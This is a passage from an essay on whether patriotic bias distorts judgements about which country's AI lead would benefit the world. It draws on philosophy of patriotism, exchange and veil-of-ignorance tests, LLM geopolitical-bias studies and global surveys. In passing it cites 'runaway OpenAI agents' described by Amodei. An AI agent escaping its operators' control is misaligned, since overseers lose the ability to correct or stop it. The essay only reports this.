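In Keller's view, loyalty to a parent or friend does not have this problem, because people can love a father while having a low opinion of him. Loyalty to a country differs at the first step. In *The trouble with patriotism*, an interview with Sardoč, Keller adds that countries are too big and varied to have a single character, and that their histories contain some of the best and worst of what people can do. A patriot imagines that the country is good at its core and that its crimes do not represent it. In *The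 Ethics of Patriotism*, a review of Keller's debate with two other philosophers, Hernandez illustrates Keller's view with Americans who still justify the invasion of Iraq by saying there could have been weapons of mass destruction.

If Keller is right, a patriot's opinion that her country's AI lead would be best for everyone is almost no evidence that it would be, because she would have held that opinion either way.

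The simplest reply is to deny the first step: a patriot can say that she needs no reason to care about her country beyond its being her home. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that this is patriotism, though it also quotes a comparison to "the love of an ass for its stall". The reply avoids the charge of bad faith, but a person who gives it has claimed only partiality, not that her country's values are superior.

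### Callan's reply and its limits

Callan (2011), in *Patriotism Without Bad Faith*, thinks that Keller confuses two meanings of "country". The word can mean a state or a community of people that stretches from the past into the future. Keller cites the South African journalist Rian Malan, who wrote about the violence of apartheid, as a man who loves his country without being a patriot. Callan replies that Malan thought the apartheid state was rotten, but plainly not the people and land he loved.

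He also describes Zarah Ghahramani, an Iranian student whom the authorities imprisoned and tortured for dabbling in dissident politics. She consoled herself in her cell with the thought that her interrogators "could never have Iran". She loved a tolerant and humane Iran that did not exist yet, and her picture of it drew on medieval Persian poets and the Spaniard Federico García Lorca. Callan justifies love like hers by the value of more than 70 million lives and a reasonable hope that Iranians can build just institutions. This justification does not depend on flattering beliefs about Iran's record, so she has no need to protect such beliefs from evidence.

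This is a good defence of patriotism, but it doesn't support the superiority claim, which is about what a state would do with an AI lead. An American who follows Callan can love Americans and hope that their government will use AI well without predicting that it will, and a Chinese patriot can love China and dread what the CCP would do with better models. Callan defends patriots against the charge of bad faith when their patriotism does not rely on a belief in their country's superiority.

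Costa (2011) replied to Callan in *The Fragility of Patriotism* and thought that Callan had overlooked his best counterexample, the poet Anthony Hecht. Hecht fought as an American infantryman in the Second World War and saw machine-gunners in his company kill a group of German women and children who were walking towards them with white flags. The soldiers spent the rest of the day making excuses, such as that the women might have been carrying bombs. Late in his life, Hecht said in an interview that the morning had left him "without the least vestige of patriotism". Costa argues that Hecht had been a real patriot, willing to die for his country, and that he changed his mind when he saw the evidence. If Keller answers that Hecht had been disposed to deceive himself all along and the massacre merely overwhelmed that disposition, no behaviour could count against Keller's theory.

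Everyone, including scientists, interprets new information in light of what they already believe, and inquiry would be impossible otherwise. So Costa would call resistance to evidence bad faith only if someone keeps discarding compelling evidence of almost any kind. An American with good independent reasons to think American labs are careful may therefore doubt a surprising report to the contrary. The engineer who started with even odds had no such reasons for discounting evidence, and she would have needed to give Chinese labs the same benefit of the doubt.

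But Costa doubts that Callan can separate a people from its government so neatly, since many unjust governments are popular. She also thinks that hope can itself become bad faith when circumstances are bad enough. She concludes that patriotism without self-deception is possible but fragile, because an honest patriot may learn something that ends their loyalty.

### Whether patriots ought to think well of their country

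Some philosophers hold that good friends should think better of each other than the evidence supports. If someone accuses you of being rude, a good friend looks for a kinder explanation. Anna Brinkerhoff's *Patriotic Doxastic Partialism* (listed on PhilPeople as a 2026 article) considers whether patriots should think of their country in the same way ("doxastic" means "concerning belief"). If so, a bias that Keller calls a vice is part of being a good patriot.

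There are several arguments for thinking well of one's country. People find it easier to love a country they admire, and those who think their country good are more willing to vote, pay taxes and make sacrifices for it. A shared belief that the country is good may also hold together a state that contains several nations. Brinkerhoff's main example is Canada, where the values of English and French Canadians have converged but support for Quebec's secession did not fall as a result, so shared values are apparently not enough to hold the country together. But a good patriot need not deny what is plainly true, and thinking well of Canada does not include believing it superior in a way that would justify interfering in other countries.

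Brinkerhoff nonetheless rejects the view. Canadians who think too well of Canada will underestimate what the state did to Indigenous children in its residential schools. This insults the victims and makes it harder to design effective reforms, so it is bad for Canada as well as unjust. Patriots cannot fix the problem by switching between a flattering view of their country and an accurate one, since people cannot change their beliefs to suit the occasion.

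She proposes that patriotism should guide attention instead of belief. A patriotic Canadian may dwell on the country's achievements, its landscape and its butter tarts most of the time, then turn to its crimes when they matter. Attention can shift while beliefs about the facts stay the same.

For someone comparing AI leads, this is safer advice than a duty to hold flattering beliefs, but it still leaves a lot of room for error. People form beliefs from what they have been attending to, as the war study suggests. An American who has spent years reading about American inventions and Chinese censorship will judge from a one-sided set of examples, even if each one is accurate. She therefore has to switch to impartial attention early enough to affect what she reads before she judges.

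In 2018, Brinkerhoff and Nomy Arpaly argued that friendship reliably causes people to overestimate their friends, and that philosophers have mistaken this effect for a requirement of friendship. Patriotism may likewise cause people to overestimate their countries without requiring them to. If so, Keller is wrong that patriotism by its nature involves self-deception, but right to expect a lot of it among patriots. Only the second point matters for assessing a patriot's forecast about AI.

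### Carr and Niebuhr on powerful nations

Two writers between the world wars described the same error in whole nations, long before the experiments. In *The Twenty Years' Crisis* (1939), the British historian and former diplomat E. H. Carr argued that dominant groups identify their own interest with that of their community, and that dominant nations identify theirs with that of the world. Free trade suited nineteenth-century Britain because its industries could outcompete everyone else's, and British economists concluded that it suited all countries. Countries satisfied with their position likewise praise peace as a universal interest when it also preserves what they have. Carr's American examples include Woodrow Wilson, who in 1915 told newly naturalised citizens to think first of America but always also to think first of humanity. Carr noted that these instructions were slightly easier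 to reconcile because Wilson also said the United States had been founded for humanity's benefit.

Carr would have looked for the interest behind a claim like Anthropic's good scenario, in which the world economy runs on American AI and prospers. His method also applies to challengers. A rule against technological monopolies would help China as long as it is behind, and Chinese officials may sincerely believe that the rule would help everyone.

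The American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr explained why such beliefs feel unselfish. In *Moral Man and Immoral Society* (1932), he argued that patriotism turns individual unselfishness into national selfishness. A soldier who risks his life for his country, or an engineer who turns down a higher salary to work on its defences, knows he is making a sacrifice, so it is hard for him to see the cause as self-interested. Niebuhr also thought that nations benefit from making a "double claim" on their citizens' loyalty, as their own special community (the partiality claim) and as the embodiment of universal values (the superiority claim). He held that nations need some dishonesty to get the full benefit of both.

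Neither writer shows that a claim is false whenever it suits the nation that makes it. Defeating Nazi Germany served Britain's interests and was also far better for the world than a German victory. Carr's suspicion of British moral language misled him about Nazi Germany. In the first edition of his book, he described the Munich agreement, which gave Hitler part of Czechoslovakia, as coming close to peaceful change. He removed the passage after the war. A reader who treats every universal claim as disguised self-interest may fail to notice when one power is much worse than another.

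### Self-deception, rhetoric and shows of loyalty

Carr and Niebuhr had both sincere believers and cynics in mind. A self-deceived official believes, partly out of loyalty, that his country's lead would be best for everyone. A cynic doesn't believe the claim, or doesn't care whether it is true, and makes it because Brazilians or voters may respond to it. *Truth and Loyalty* (Sleat, 2023) discusses another possibility, that people decide what to believe by what will show loyalty to their group. An American senator might call his country the hope of mankind much as he would stand for the anthem, without having thought about the claim enough to deceive himself about it.

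People in these cases tend to behave differently. A self-deceived official says much the same thing in private as in public, and may act on it even when doing so hurts his interests. A cynical one is more likely to drop the claim when the audience changes or when acting on it would hurt him. A person showing loyalty may be most insistent when other members of the group are listening. None of these signs is conclusive, partly because people can come to believe what they repeat in their jobs. For example, Xi spoke of national competitiveness to Chinese scientists and of international cooperation to foreigners nine days later. This looks like rhetoric, but the two speeches do not contradict each other, and he may believe that a stronger China will share more.

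Readers are biased about this question too. An American will find it natural to treat Amodei as sincere and Guo Jiakun as a propagandist, and many Chinese readers will do the reverse. Censorship makes the question even harder to answer in China.

Motives other than loyalty can also bias a judgement about AI. Anthropic's staff would profit if the US government adopted policies that held back Chinese competitors, and they may want to think well of their company at least as much as of their country. A French citizen working there could have the same bias without any loyalty to America. Some people want their own country to come out badly, for instance because they dislike its government or pride themselves on seeing through its myths. That wish can affect what they read and how hard they examine it, just as loyalty can.

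### How directly the evidence bears on AI

None of these studies asked people about an AI lead. Herrmann's comes closest because it examines what citizens believe about other countries and how consistently they apply norms to them. Judging whether China would abuse an AI lead is a similar task, so the result gives a direct reason to suspect bias in Americans, though it does not show how large that bias is. The study covered the general public, and the people who make AI policy know much more, but that may not make them much less biased. In 2012, Richard West and colleagues tested whether more cognitively sophisticated people are better at noticing their own biases and found that they are not.

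The surveys about world history and the war bear on AI only by analogy. A student who exaggerates Russia's part in history has made an error about the past that had no consequences for her, and she may have made it through ignorance. Callan mentions a closer parallel from the Second World War, when young American infantrymen commonly believed that their country made the best tanks, until some of them noticed that German tanks outgunned them. Anyone can similarly check a belief about who has the better AI by testing two models on the same tasks, but nobody can test how kindly a country would use a decisive lead until it has one.

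The published arguments are direct evidence of uneven standards, but weaker evidence of what causes them. Amodei praised American companies' care in an essay that also gave evidence of their carelessness, and the Chinese foreign ministry never says how a dominant China would differ from a dominant America. Loyalty could explain both cases, but so could commercial interest, diplomacy or ordinary carelessness in argument.

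Finding motivated reasoning behind a belief does not settle which country's AI lead would be better. If an American believes a US lead is best for the world only because she is American, her confidence is not evidence for the claim, but the claim may still be true.

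## Exchanging the countries and exchanging places

An American who suspects that loyalty has shaped her opinion about an AI lead can use the exchange test, since she will not learn much by introspection. She restates the argument with the countries, or her own place, exchanged, and checks whether her verdict changes and why. She can swap the countries' names and keep the facts, so that whatever the argument said about the United States now applies to China and vice versa. Or she can leave the countries as they are and suppose that she does not know which is hers.

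### Exchanging the names

Suppose someone reads that a government has built an AI system that could shut down a rival's power grid, and that it calls the system purely defensive. If she believes that description when the government is American but doubts it when the government is Chinese, with all else the same, her judgment is partial. That may be acceptable if she is deciding which country to support, but it can't help to show that an American lead would be better for everyone.

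Changing only the name is hard, though, because a country's name brings many facts to mind. An American reader who sees "China" thinks of censorship and one-party rule, even if the text mentions neither. If her verdict changes when the countries are exchanged, the cause may be the name itself or something she believes about the country. To find out, she has to identify the fact that made the difference and imagine that fact exchanged too. If she doubts the Chinese government because no Chinese newspaper could expose a lie about the system, she should equally doubt an American government that had silenced its newspapers. If she would still believe that American government, she has not yet found her real reason.

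### A Chinese call for a 12 to 24 month lead

Anthropic's proposal for an American lead of 12 to 24 months is specific enough to test by exchanging the countries. In the exchanged version, a Chinese laboratory calls for China's best models to be 12 to 24 months ahead of America's by 2028, on the same grounds. An American who found the original convincing goes through the Chinese version premise by premise. In the table, "fails on the name" means that she would reject the Chinese premise but has no fact to justify treating it differently from the original.

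| Premise in the Chinese version | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A close race pushes companies and governments to neglect safety | Survives | The pressure is the same whoever is ahead |
| If America had the best model first, it could break further into Chinese infrastructure | Survives | First access would give either government the same opportunity |
| Elected governments should shape the rules for AI | Fails on a fact | China's leaders do not face competitive national elections |
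| An American lead would make repression cheaper and help autocrats copy it | Fails on a fact, at least in part | The original evidence concerns the CCP's surveillance in Xinjiang and its exports |
| American labs take fewer precautions | Fails on a fact, but open to dispute | The published comparisons favour American labs |
| American labs copy Chinese models at Chinese expense | Fails on a fact | The most capable models are American |
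| An overwhelming Chinese advantage deters aggression | Fails on the name, unless China is the likelier aggressor | Either country could use the same advantage to deter or to attack |
| Safety talks go best when China has a large advantage | Fails on the name | Either leader would gain influence over the other |
| A large lead gives Beijing leverage over Washington on trade | Fails on the name | Leverage benefits whoever has it |
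| Chinese AI becomes the backbone of the world economy | Fails on the name | Foreign customers depend on a supplier in both versions |

The premise about infrastructure is, if anything, stronger in the Chinese version. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into an attack. Anthropic asks its readers to imagine that a Chinese lab had built such a model first, but Chinese readers have already seen an American lab do so. Anthropic quotes a Chinese security analyst who wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted an automatic Gatling gun. An American might answer that the partners used the model for defence, and Firefox did fix more security bugs with it in a month than in all of 2025. That is relevant evidence about conduct, but the premise was about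 what a government could do with first access, and it applies equally to both governments.

The Chinese lab could not simply copy the original evidence on precautions. Anthropic reports that none of the 13 leading Chinese labs had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks as of 2025. It also cites an April 2026 assessment in which Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, refused requests related to such weapons far less often than leading American models. The Chinese lab could reply by citing the runaway OpenAI agents that Amodei described. The two sides would then be arguing about which labs are more careful, and evidence can help settle that question.

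Anthropic also recommends "locking in trusted American infrastructure now" so that Chinese AI companies cannot gain a foothold abroad. If "Chinese" replaced "American" in that phrase, many Americans would see a plan to make other countries dependent on Beijing. They might be right, but a Kenyan could likewise see the original as a plan to make other countries dependent on the United States.

The impartial case for preferring America therefore depends on the premises about forms of government, repression and precautions. An American who rejects the Chinese lab's call for those reasons is consistent, though she still has to show that those premises are true. If she would reject it even if China had had decades of free elections and careful laboratories, her reason is partiality.

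The lead that the Chinese lab argues for would also be harder to achieve. American labs are already ahead, and an analysis that Anthropic cites projects that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Chinese policymakers would therefore have to overtake the United States before they had a lead to protect. This affects which policies might work, but it is no reason to think that either country's lead would be better.

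A premise can also pass the test of exchanging the countries and still be false. The newsletter ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* disputes the assumption that the next two years will decide the competition. It points out that in January 2025 Amodei expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, whereas Anthropic's date is now 2028. If this is a good objection, it applies equally to the Chinese lab's argument.

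Chinese readers can apply the test to their own government's arguments. Xi says that China is always committed to providing international public goods in AI. A Chinese reader who believes him but would dismiss the same sentence from an American president should explain the difference. China's freely downloadable models and America's limits on chip sales would be relevant, but the reader would also have to consider whether China would keep its models open once it was ahead.

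### Exchanged names in experiments on people

In a classic Cold War experiment, the psychologist Stuart Oskamp reported in 1965 that American university students judged similar or identical actions more favourably when the United States took them than when the Soviet Union did. In *A factor-analytic study of the double standard* (1968), Oskamp and Hartry asked 320 first-year students to rate 50 actions that both countries had recently taken. They used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups items people tend to rate alike. The ratings produced a similar group of warlike or hostile actions for each country, but the three smaller groups had little in common between the two countries. The students therefore seem to have had a similar idea of what counts as hostile for both countries, but to have connected the other actions differently depending on who took them.

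Some respondents may have had good reasons for judging the two countries differently. Two governments can send soldiers abroad for very different purposes, and a short questionnaire item leaves the purpose out. Loyalty to one's own country cannot be the whole explanation. *U.S. and Canadian Attitudes Toward International Interactions* later compared American and French-Canadian students' answers to parallel questionnaires about American and Soviet actions, and found a double standard in both groups. Canada was an American ally, so the Canadians may have been loyal to their side in the Cold War, or they may have shared some belief about how the Soviet Union behaved.

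People who visit a rival country sometimes notice that the two sides hold similar views of each other. In *Perceiving a Competitor*, Abbe (2026) recalls the psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner, who wrote in 1961, after visiting the Soviet Union, that Russians' distorted picture of America was "curiously similar to our view of them". Abbe finds the same pattern today between the United States and China, which each call the other expansionist and exploitative. Matching accusations are a good reason to check the evidence for each, but they could both be true.

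More recent experiments help explain why the name matters in some cases and not in others. In 2023, Joshua Kertzer, a political scientist at Harvard, and four colleagues repeated a range of survey experiments while varying how abstract the stories were. The identity of the countries changed the results only in specific situations, and adding context weakened the effects the experiments were designed to detect. A reader who reacts strongly to one sentence with the countries exchanged may therefore react less strongly when she sees the whole argument. In another study that year, Kertzer and two co-authors surveyed people in four democracies and members of the Israeli parliament, and found that the word "democracy" has its own reputation, which is considerably more favourable in wars than in crises. An American who reads "the United States" probably adds some of that reputation without noticing,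 along with what she knows of the country's actual record.

### Exchanged names in prompts to language models

Researchers can give a language model the same question thousands of times with one word changed, which nobody could do with a person. The results matter to analysts who use models to help compare countries, and they show several ways an exchange can go wrong, but they are not evidence about human loyalty.

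In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025), Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues gave models neutral summaries of historical events, each with two countries' positions on it, and asked which position was correct. On the fourteen events involving the United States and China, GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, chose the American position in 81% of its answers, and in 83% when the prompt also told it to be unbiased. When the researchers stated which country held each position, the American share was 71%. When they swapped the country names, the American share fell to 26% and the Chinese share was 31%. The model rejected both positions in the other 43% of its answers.

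The names clearly affected the answers, because a judge who looked only at the content would still have had a strong preference after the swap. But this does not show that the model favoured America. One of the topics was early American sanctions against China, and swapping the labels would have China defending sanctions against itself. It is reasonable to reject both positions as incorrect or misleading in that case, and Salnikov and colleagues suggest that confusion may explain such answers. To test for national partiality, a swap has to produce an argument that the other country could actually make.

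Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, changed the supposed author instead. Four models rated their agreement with 4,800 statements on political and health topics under ten attributions, for a total of 192,000 ratings. All four gave lower ratings when the prompt attributed a statement to "a person from China". The Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner had the largest drop, with agreement about 6 points lower than when no author was given, and 24 points lower on international politics. It rated its agreement with one statement supporting Taiwan's sovereignty at 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was Chinese, with the explanation that a Chinese person should accept Beijing's position.

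The Chinese model marked down Chinese authors most, so national loyalty does not explain this. Germani and Spitale think the models' ratings reflected an assumption that people agree with their governments. Grok 2, an American model, rated a statement in favour of universal public healthcare 95% when it was attributed to "a person" but 0% when it was attributed to "a person from the USA". People can make the same mistake. An American reading a Chinese scholar's defence of open AI models may wonder whether Beijing approved it and never consider whether the argument is good.

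A changed answer can also reflect a habit of agreeing with whatever the question asserts. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* by keeping the countries' names in place and reversing the claims. They asked, for example, whether an American commitment to defend Taiwan would do more to preserve stability than to undermine it, and then whether it would do more to undermine stability. If a model agrees with both, its answers don't show an opinion about Taiwan. The reversal affected the Chinese model Qwen and the French model Mistral equally, but on a scale from −2 (most pro-China) to +2 (most pro-US), Qwen averaged −0.73 and Mistral averaged close to zero.

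The five Chinese models averaged −0.75 and the five American models +0.12. The gap was ten times as large on Taiwan as on the dollar's dominance. Language mattered about as much as the developer's country. All 11 models gave more pro-China answers in Mandarin than in English, by an average of 0.84 points. Someone who asks a model to compare two AI leads should therefore reverse the claim as well as the names, and ask in both languages.

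Which countries models favour also depends on the kind of decision. In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), models generally recommended uncooperative actions more often to Russia, China and India than to the United States and Britain. But they were typically less likely to recommend intervention to China and Russia than to the other three countries.

### When a different verdict is justified

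In the largest recent exchange of this kind, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used 76 crisis scenarios and put each of the nine nuclear-armed states in the role of the country making the decision. Eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 31% of answers when the country was North Korea, 20% when it was Pakistan and 10% when it was the United States. The rate for China was just below Britain's.

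Jensen and colleagues decline to call the models biased against North Korea, because that would require a neutral reference point, an independent standard for how much the advice ought to differ between countries. Pakistan does threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, so an adviser who ignored this would be giving bad advice. In a smaller set of answers that the researchers read closely, a quarter of those about China mentioned its pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. Each model answered every prompt five times, and all five answers matched for only 43% of the crisis prompts, so a single answer that changes when the countries are exchanged may be noise.

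The main error in using the exchange test is to treat every changed verdict as bias. Some differences between countries are good reasons to judge them differently. Suppose an American lab and a Chinese lab both promise to let outside inspectors examine their most dangerous models. If inspectors at the American lab can publish what they find and those at the Chinese lab cannot, the American promise deserves more trust. A judge applying the test can say so, as long as she gives this reason.

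The reason also has to bear on the premise in question. "China is authoritarian" is relevant to whether Chinese citizens could stop their government from misusing AI, but it has little bearing on whether a Nigerian bank would pay less for a Chinese model. An American who gives the same answer to every premise is using a true fact as an excuse. She also has to accept the fact's implications when they count against her own side, so if she treats China's conduct towards its neighbours as evidence of how it would use an AI lead, she has to treat America's wars as evidence of how America would use one.

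Identical verdicts do not prove that a judge is fair. Someone who remembers her first answer can make her second one match, which is why experimenters often show each version to a different group. Others treat the two countries alike because it feels even-handed. A person who gives the same marks for free speech to a government that jails its critics and one that doesn't is mistaken, even though she passes the exchange test.

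### Not knowing which country is yours

The second form of the test keeps all the differences between the countries and hides only the judge's position. The philosopher John Rawls called this a veil of ignorance in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He asked people to choose principles for a society without knowing their place in it. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* explains that this rules out self-interested reasoning, because people cannot favour themselves if they don't know who they are. The economist John Harsanyi had proposed a similar device in the 1950s, but he and Rawls drew different conclusions from it.

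Harsanyi's judge assumes an equal chance of being anyone and chooses the option with the highest expected benefit, which is also the option with the highest average benefit. The people behind Rawls's veil don't know their chances of being in any position. Rawls thought that, given this and how much was at stake, they would want the worst-off position to be as good as possible.

The invented payoffs used earlier for the break-even weight show how the two rules can disagree. In one version, a US lead gives each American 10 units, each Chinese person 1 and everyone else 4, while a Chinese lead gives them 2, 6 and 3 respectively. A judge with an equal chance of being any of the world's 8.25 billion people has a 4% chance of being American, 17% of being Chinese and 79% of being neither.

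| Rule behind the veil | US lead | Chinese lead | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi: equal chance of being anyone | 3.73 | 3.47 | US lead |
| Rawls: the worst-off group | 1 (Chinese) | 2 (Americans) | Chinese lead |
| Equal chance of being any American or Chinese person | 2.75 | 5.22 | Chinese lead |
| Coin toss between America and China | 5.5 | 4 | US lead |

Harsanyi's judge chooses the US lead because it is better for third countries, where most people live. Rawls's judge chooses the Chinese lead because nobody under it gets less than 2 units. In the other two rows, the judge sets up the veil carelessly. Many people who try the exercise will probably imagine a coin toss between being American and being Chinese. This leaves out everyone else, and it gives each American about four times the weight of each Chinese person, because the two countries get equal probability but the US has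 fewer people.

Rawls's rule also depends on how people are grouped. Suppose the Chinese population includes a persecuted minority of 12 million who would get nothing under a Chinese lead and 1 unit under an American one. The worst-off people are then better off under the American lead, so Rawls's judge now prefers that lead, but Harsanyi's average for the Chinese lead falls by less than 0.01. A judge who cares most about Xinjiang and one who cares most about average living standards can therefore disagree even if both are impartial.

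Rawls would not have applied the rule to the world in this way. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he imagined representatives of whole peoples behind the veil, not knowing their own people's size or strength, and argued that they would agree on equality and non-intervention. Such representatives might refuse to choose which of two countries should lead, and instead look for rules to limit what any leading country could do.

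Medical ethicists also disagree about what odds to assume behind the veil. According to *The Intensive Care Lifeboat*, many people take the veil to favour the worst off, but others have proposed that a rational egoist behind it would assume equal chances. *Cultural theory and political philosophy* adds that people's attitudes to ambiguous risks affect what they choose behind the veil. Two Americans who set aside their nationality might therefore still disagree if one were more cautious than the other.

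Experiments suggest that the exercise can change people's judgements. In *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (2019), Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman report seven experiments with 6,261 participants. One used a well-known dilemma in which pushing a man off a footbridge would stop a runaway trolley and save five others. Some participants first considered what they would want if they were equally likely to be any of the six people, so that pushing would give them a five in six chance of survival instead of one in six. They were then more likely than the other participants to approve of pushing him. The exercise also led people to make more donations to the more effective of two charities. Ordinary perspective-taking did not explain the effects.

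None of these dilemmas involved rival countries, so the results do not show how far a veil would reduce national partiality. The footbridge case also points to a weakness in Harsanyi's veil, which, like the break-even weight, leaves out prohibitions such as McMahan's. Someone choosing behind it would favor killing an innocent person whenever this saves more lives.

The veil also does not change the judge's beliefs about the world. An American who has read only about Chinese failures will keep her low opinion of a Chinese lead behind the veil, and will sincerely say that she would choose the American lead whoever she turned out to be. Exchanging the countries' names catches this kind of bias better, because it tests how she treats the evidence.

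### Imagining being the rival

People often recommend the simpler exercise of imagining yourself in the other side's position. An American who imagines being Chinese still knows which country she is in, so this is not a veil of ignorance. It might help with the security dilemma, in which each country arms itself for defence and fails to see how threatening this looks to the other, but experiments on this kind of exercise are discouraging.

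In *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (2024), Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek report a survey experiment on the Chinese and American publics. They found signs of security-dilemma thinking, especially among Chinese respondents. Taking the other side's perspective significantly changed which policies people preferred, but it often made them favour escalation over cooperation. In *Effort versus accuracy* (2024), Landau-Wells summarises the effect as depending on what people already believed about the adversary. This makes sense, since an American who is sure that Beijing wants to dominate Asia will imagine a Chinese leader planning to do so.

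Other attempts to reduce these fears have had limited success. Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, ran parallel experiments in both countries in early 2020 and mid-2023. They prompted people to consider that each country fears the other, and tried similar prompts about trade, nuclear weapons and the difference between offensive and defensive arms, but none easily reduced people's sense of threat. According to Landau-Wells, *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes* found that perspective taking could make Americans more cooperative, but only those with particular partisan leanings.

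One likely problem is that people imagine the other side wrongly. In Landau-Wells's own experiment, with 839 participants in the United States, half explained why they found either climate change or illegal immigration dangerous by rating nine kinds of possible harm. The rest tried to guess the ratings of people who were worried about the issue. Those who shared the worry guessed better than chance, but the others were no better than chance at giving a plausible answer, and thinking first about the worried people's emotions did not significantly help. Guessing what a Chinese official fears from an American AI lead is presumably harder, since these participants were guessing about people in their own country, with no rivalry or deception involved.

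Power may also distort how people perceive threats. *The Damocles Delusion* reports experiments in which Americans perceived more threat when their country's power was rising than when it was declining. It also found that in Cold War documents, American officials' sense of their country's power was associated with a greater sense of threat. If this also holds for AI, a country that gained a large lead might feel less secure, and its citizens might take their fear as evidence about their rival when it came from their own country's position.

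Abbe recommends perspective seeking, which means gathering information about how the other side sees things and correcting one's assumptions. An American who wants to know what Chinese engineers fear from an American lead will usually learn more by reading their work or asking them than by imagining herself in their place.

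## Asking people who belong to neither country

In April 2025 a writer who was a citizen of neither the United States nor China posted *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* on LessWrong, an online forum where people who worry about AI safety often post. CCP is the Chinese Communist Party, USG is the US government, and AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly any mental work a person can. The writer thought it was probably a mistake to treat AGI as a matter of national security at all. But if AGI was going to serve the interests of whichever great power built it, the writer wanted to know what life under each would be like for a non-citizen. Amodei, Aschenbrenner and others seemed to take the answer for granted, but the writer did not find it obvious which side to support.

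Many respondents compared how the two governments treat their own citizens. Some mentioned the repression of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, and one thought the CCP would share the wealth from AGI more equally than the United States would. These comparisons address the question only indirectly, because a foreigner would be a citizen of neither country. One person addressed it more directly, arguing that Chinese censorship would make the world less likely to learn of accidents and reckless decisions, which could harm people anywhere. Someone else objected that the top AI labs publish little wherever they are. One American remarked that "America First" is controversial among American intellectuals, whereas people in China were usually confused about what other policy a country could have. If that is typical, many Chinese people who want China to lead are making only a partiality claim.

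The outsider test checks whether informed people who belong to neither country accept the superiority claim. A well-informed Kenyan should be able to accept the claim if it is true, but if people believe it only out of partiality, support should follow nationality. If nearly everyone who thinks a US lead would be best for the world is American, and nearly everyone who thinks the same of a Chinese lead is Chinese, loyalty is the most likely explanation. The test is also easier to apply than a veil of ignorance, because a Kenyan doesn't have to imagine being neither American nor Chinese.

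One forum writer cannot represent everyone outside the two countries. Pollsters have interviewed tens of thousands of outsiders, but most were ordinary members of the public, who may know little about AI or either government. The large surveys described below also did not ask which country's AI lead would be better. They asked related questions, and the answers depend heavily on the question asked.

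### Trust in each country to handle AI

Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) comes fairly close to asking people who belong to neither country. Between January and April 2025, Pew asked adults in 25 countries, including the United States, whether they trusted the European Union, the United States and China to regulate the use of AI effectively. A median of 53% trusted the EU, 37% the United States and 27% China. Among Americans, 44% trusted their own country, not much more than the median, but only 13% trusted China, about half the median.

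Support did follow nationality in one respect, since Pew Research Center found that a median of 55% trusted their own country to regulate AI, more than trusted either superpower. But the figure was 89% in India and only 22% in Greece, so people do not automatically trust their own government.

The wording of the question matters too. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes an Ipsos survey from the same spring in which 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in the 30 countries surveyed. Pew's figure was 13 points higher, perhaps because Pew asked about the country instead of the government, or about regulating effectively instead of responsibly.

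In June 2026 the London consultancy Public First asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries whose AI models they trusted. According to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*, people trusted models from their own country most, then Japanese models, with American ones just behind. Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China’s AI models lead the global race but lack in trust* reports net trust (trust minus distrust) of +22 for Japan, +16 for the United States and −8 for China. In 11 of the countries people tended to think China was ahead in capability, so they did not simply trust the country they thought was ahead.

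Both surveys put the United States ahead of China on AI, but neither shows that people want an American lead. Someone can trust an American chatbot with a work email and still not want the American government to have AI that nobody else can match. The public also wanted things that neither an American nor a Chinese lead would provide. Public First found that more than three-quarters of its respondents thought it important to keep their data inside their own country, and that majorities in nearly every country supported a pause in AI development.

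### How opinion has moved since 2024

Three larger survey series ask about the two countries in general. Pew asks whether people view each country favourably, and Gallup asks whether they approve of each country's leadership. The Democracy Perception Index, which the Alliance of Democracies Foundation publishes with the polling firm Nira Data, subtracts negative views from positive ones.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
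|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, median of 20 countries: favourable to the US | 54% | 48% | 36% |
| Pew, same countries: favourable to China | 33% | 38% | 46% |
| Gallup, median of more than 130 countries in 2025: approve of US leadership | 39% | 31% | – |
| Gallup, same measure: approve of China's leadership | 32% | 36% | – |
| Democracy Perception Index: net view of the US | +22 | −5 | −16 |
| Democracy Perception Index: net view of China | – | +14 | +7 |

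The United States fell sharply in all three. China rose in Pew's and Gallup's figures but fell in the index between 2025 and 2026, so the decline in America's reputation is much better established than any improvement in China's. The index covered 98 countries in 2026 and Pew's trend covers only 20, which may explain part of the disagreement.

*People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (Schulman, Silver and colleagues, 2026) reports Pew's results for 36 countries, from interviews between February and May 2026. People viewed China more positively in most of them, including Canada and Mexico, and the United States more positively in six: Israel, Japan, India, South Korea, the Philippines and Poland. But many outsiders evidently like China better without thinking it is freer. When Pew asked whether each government respects its own people's personal freedoms, a median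 of 39% said the United States does and 26% said China does.

A country can also have higher approval than the other and still be unpopular in many places. Ray, Vigers and Ritter (2026), in *China Edges Past U.S. in Global Approval Ratings*, report that in 45% of the countries Gallup surveyed in 2025, more people disapproved than approved of American leadership, and the same was true of Chinese leadership. Germany had the highest median approval of the four powers in the survey, at 48%.

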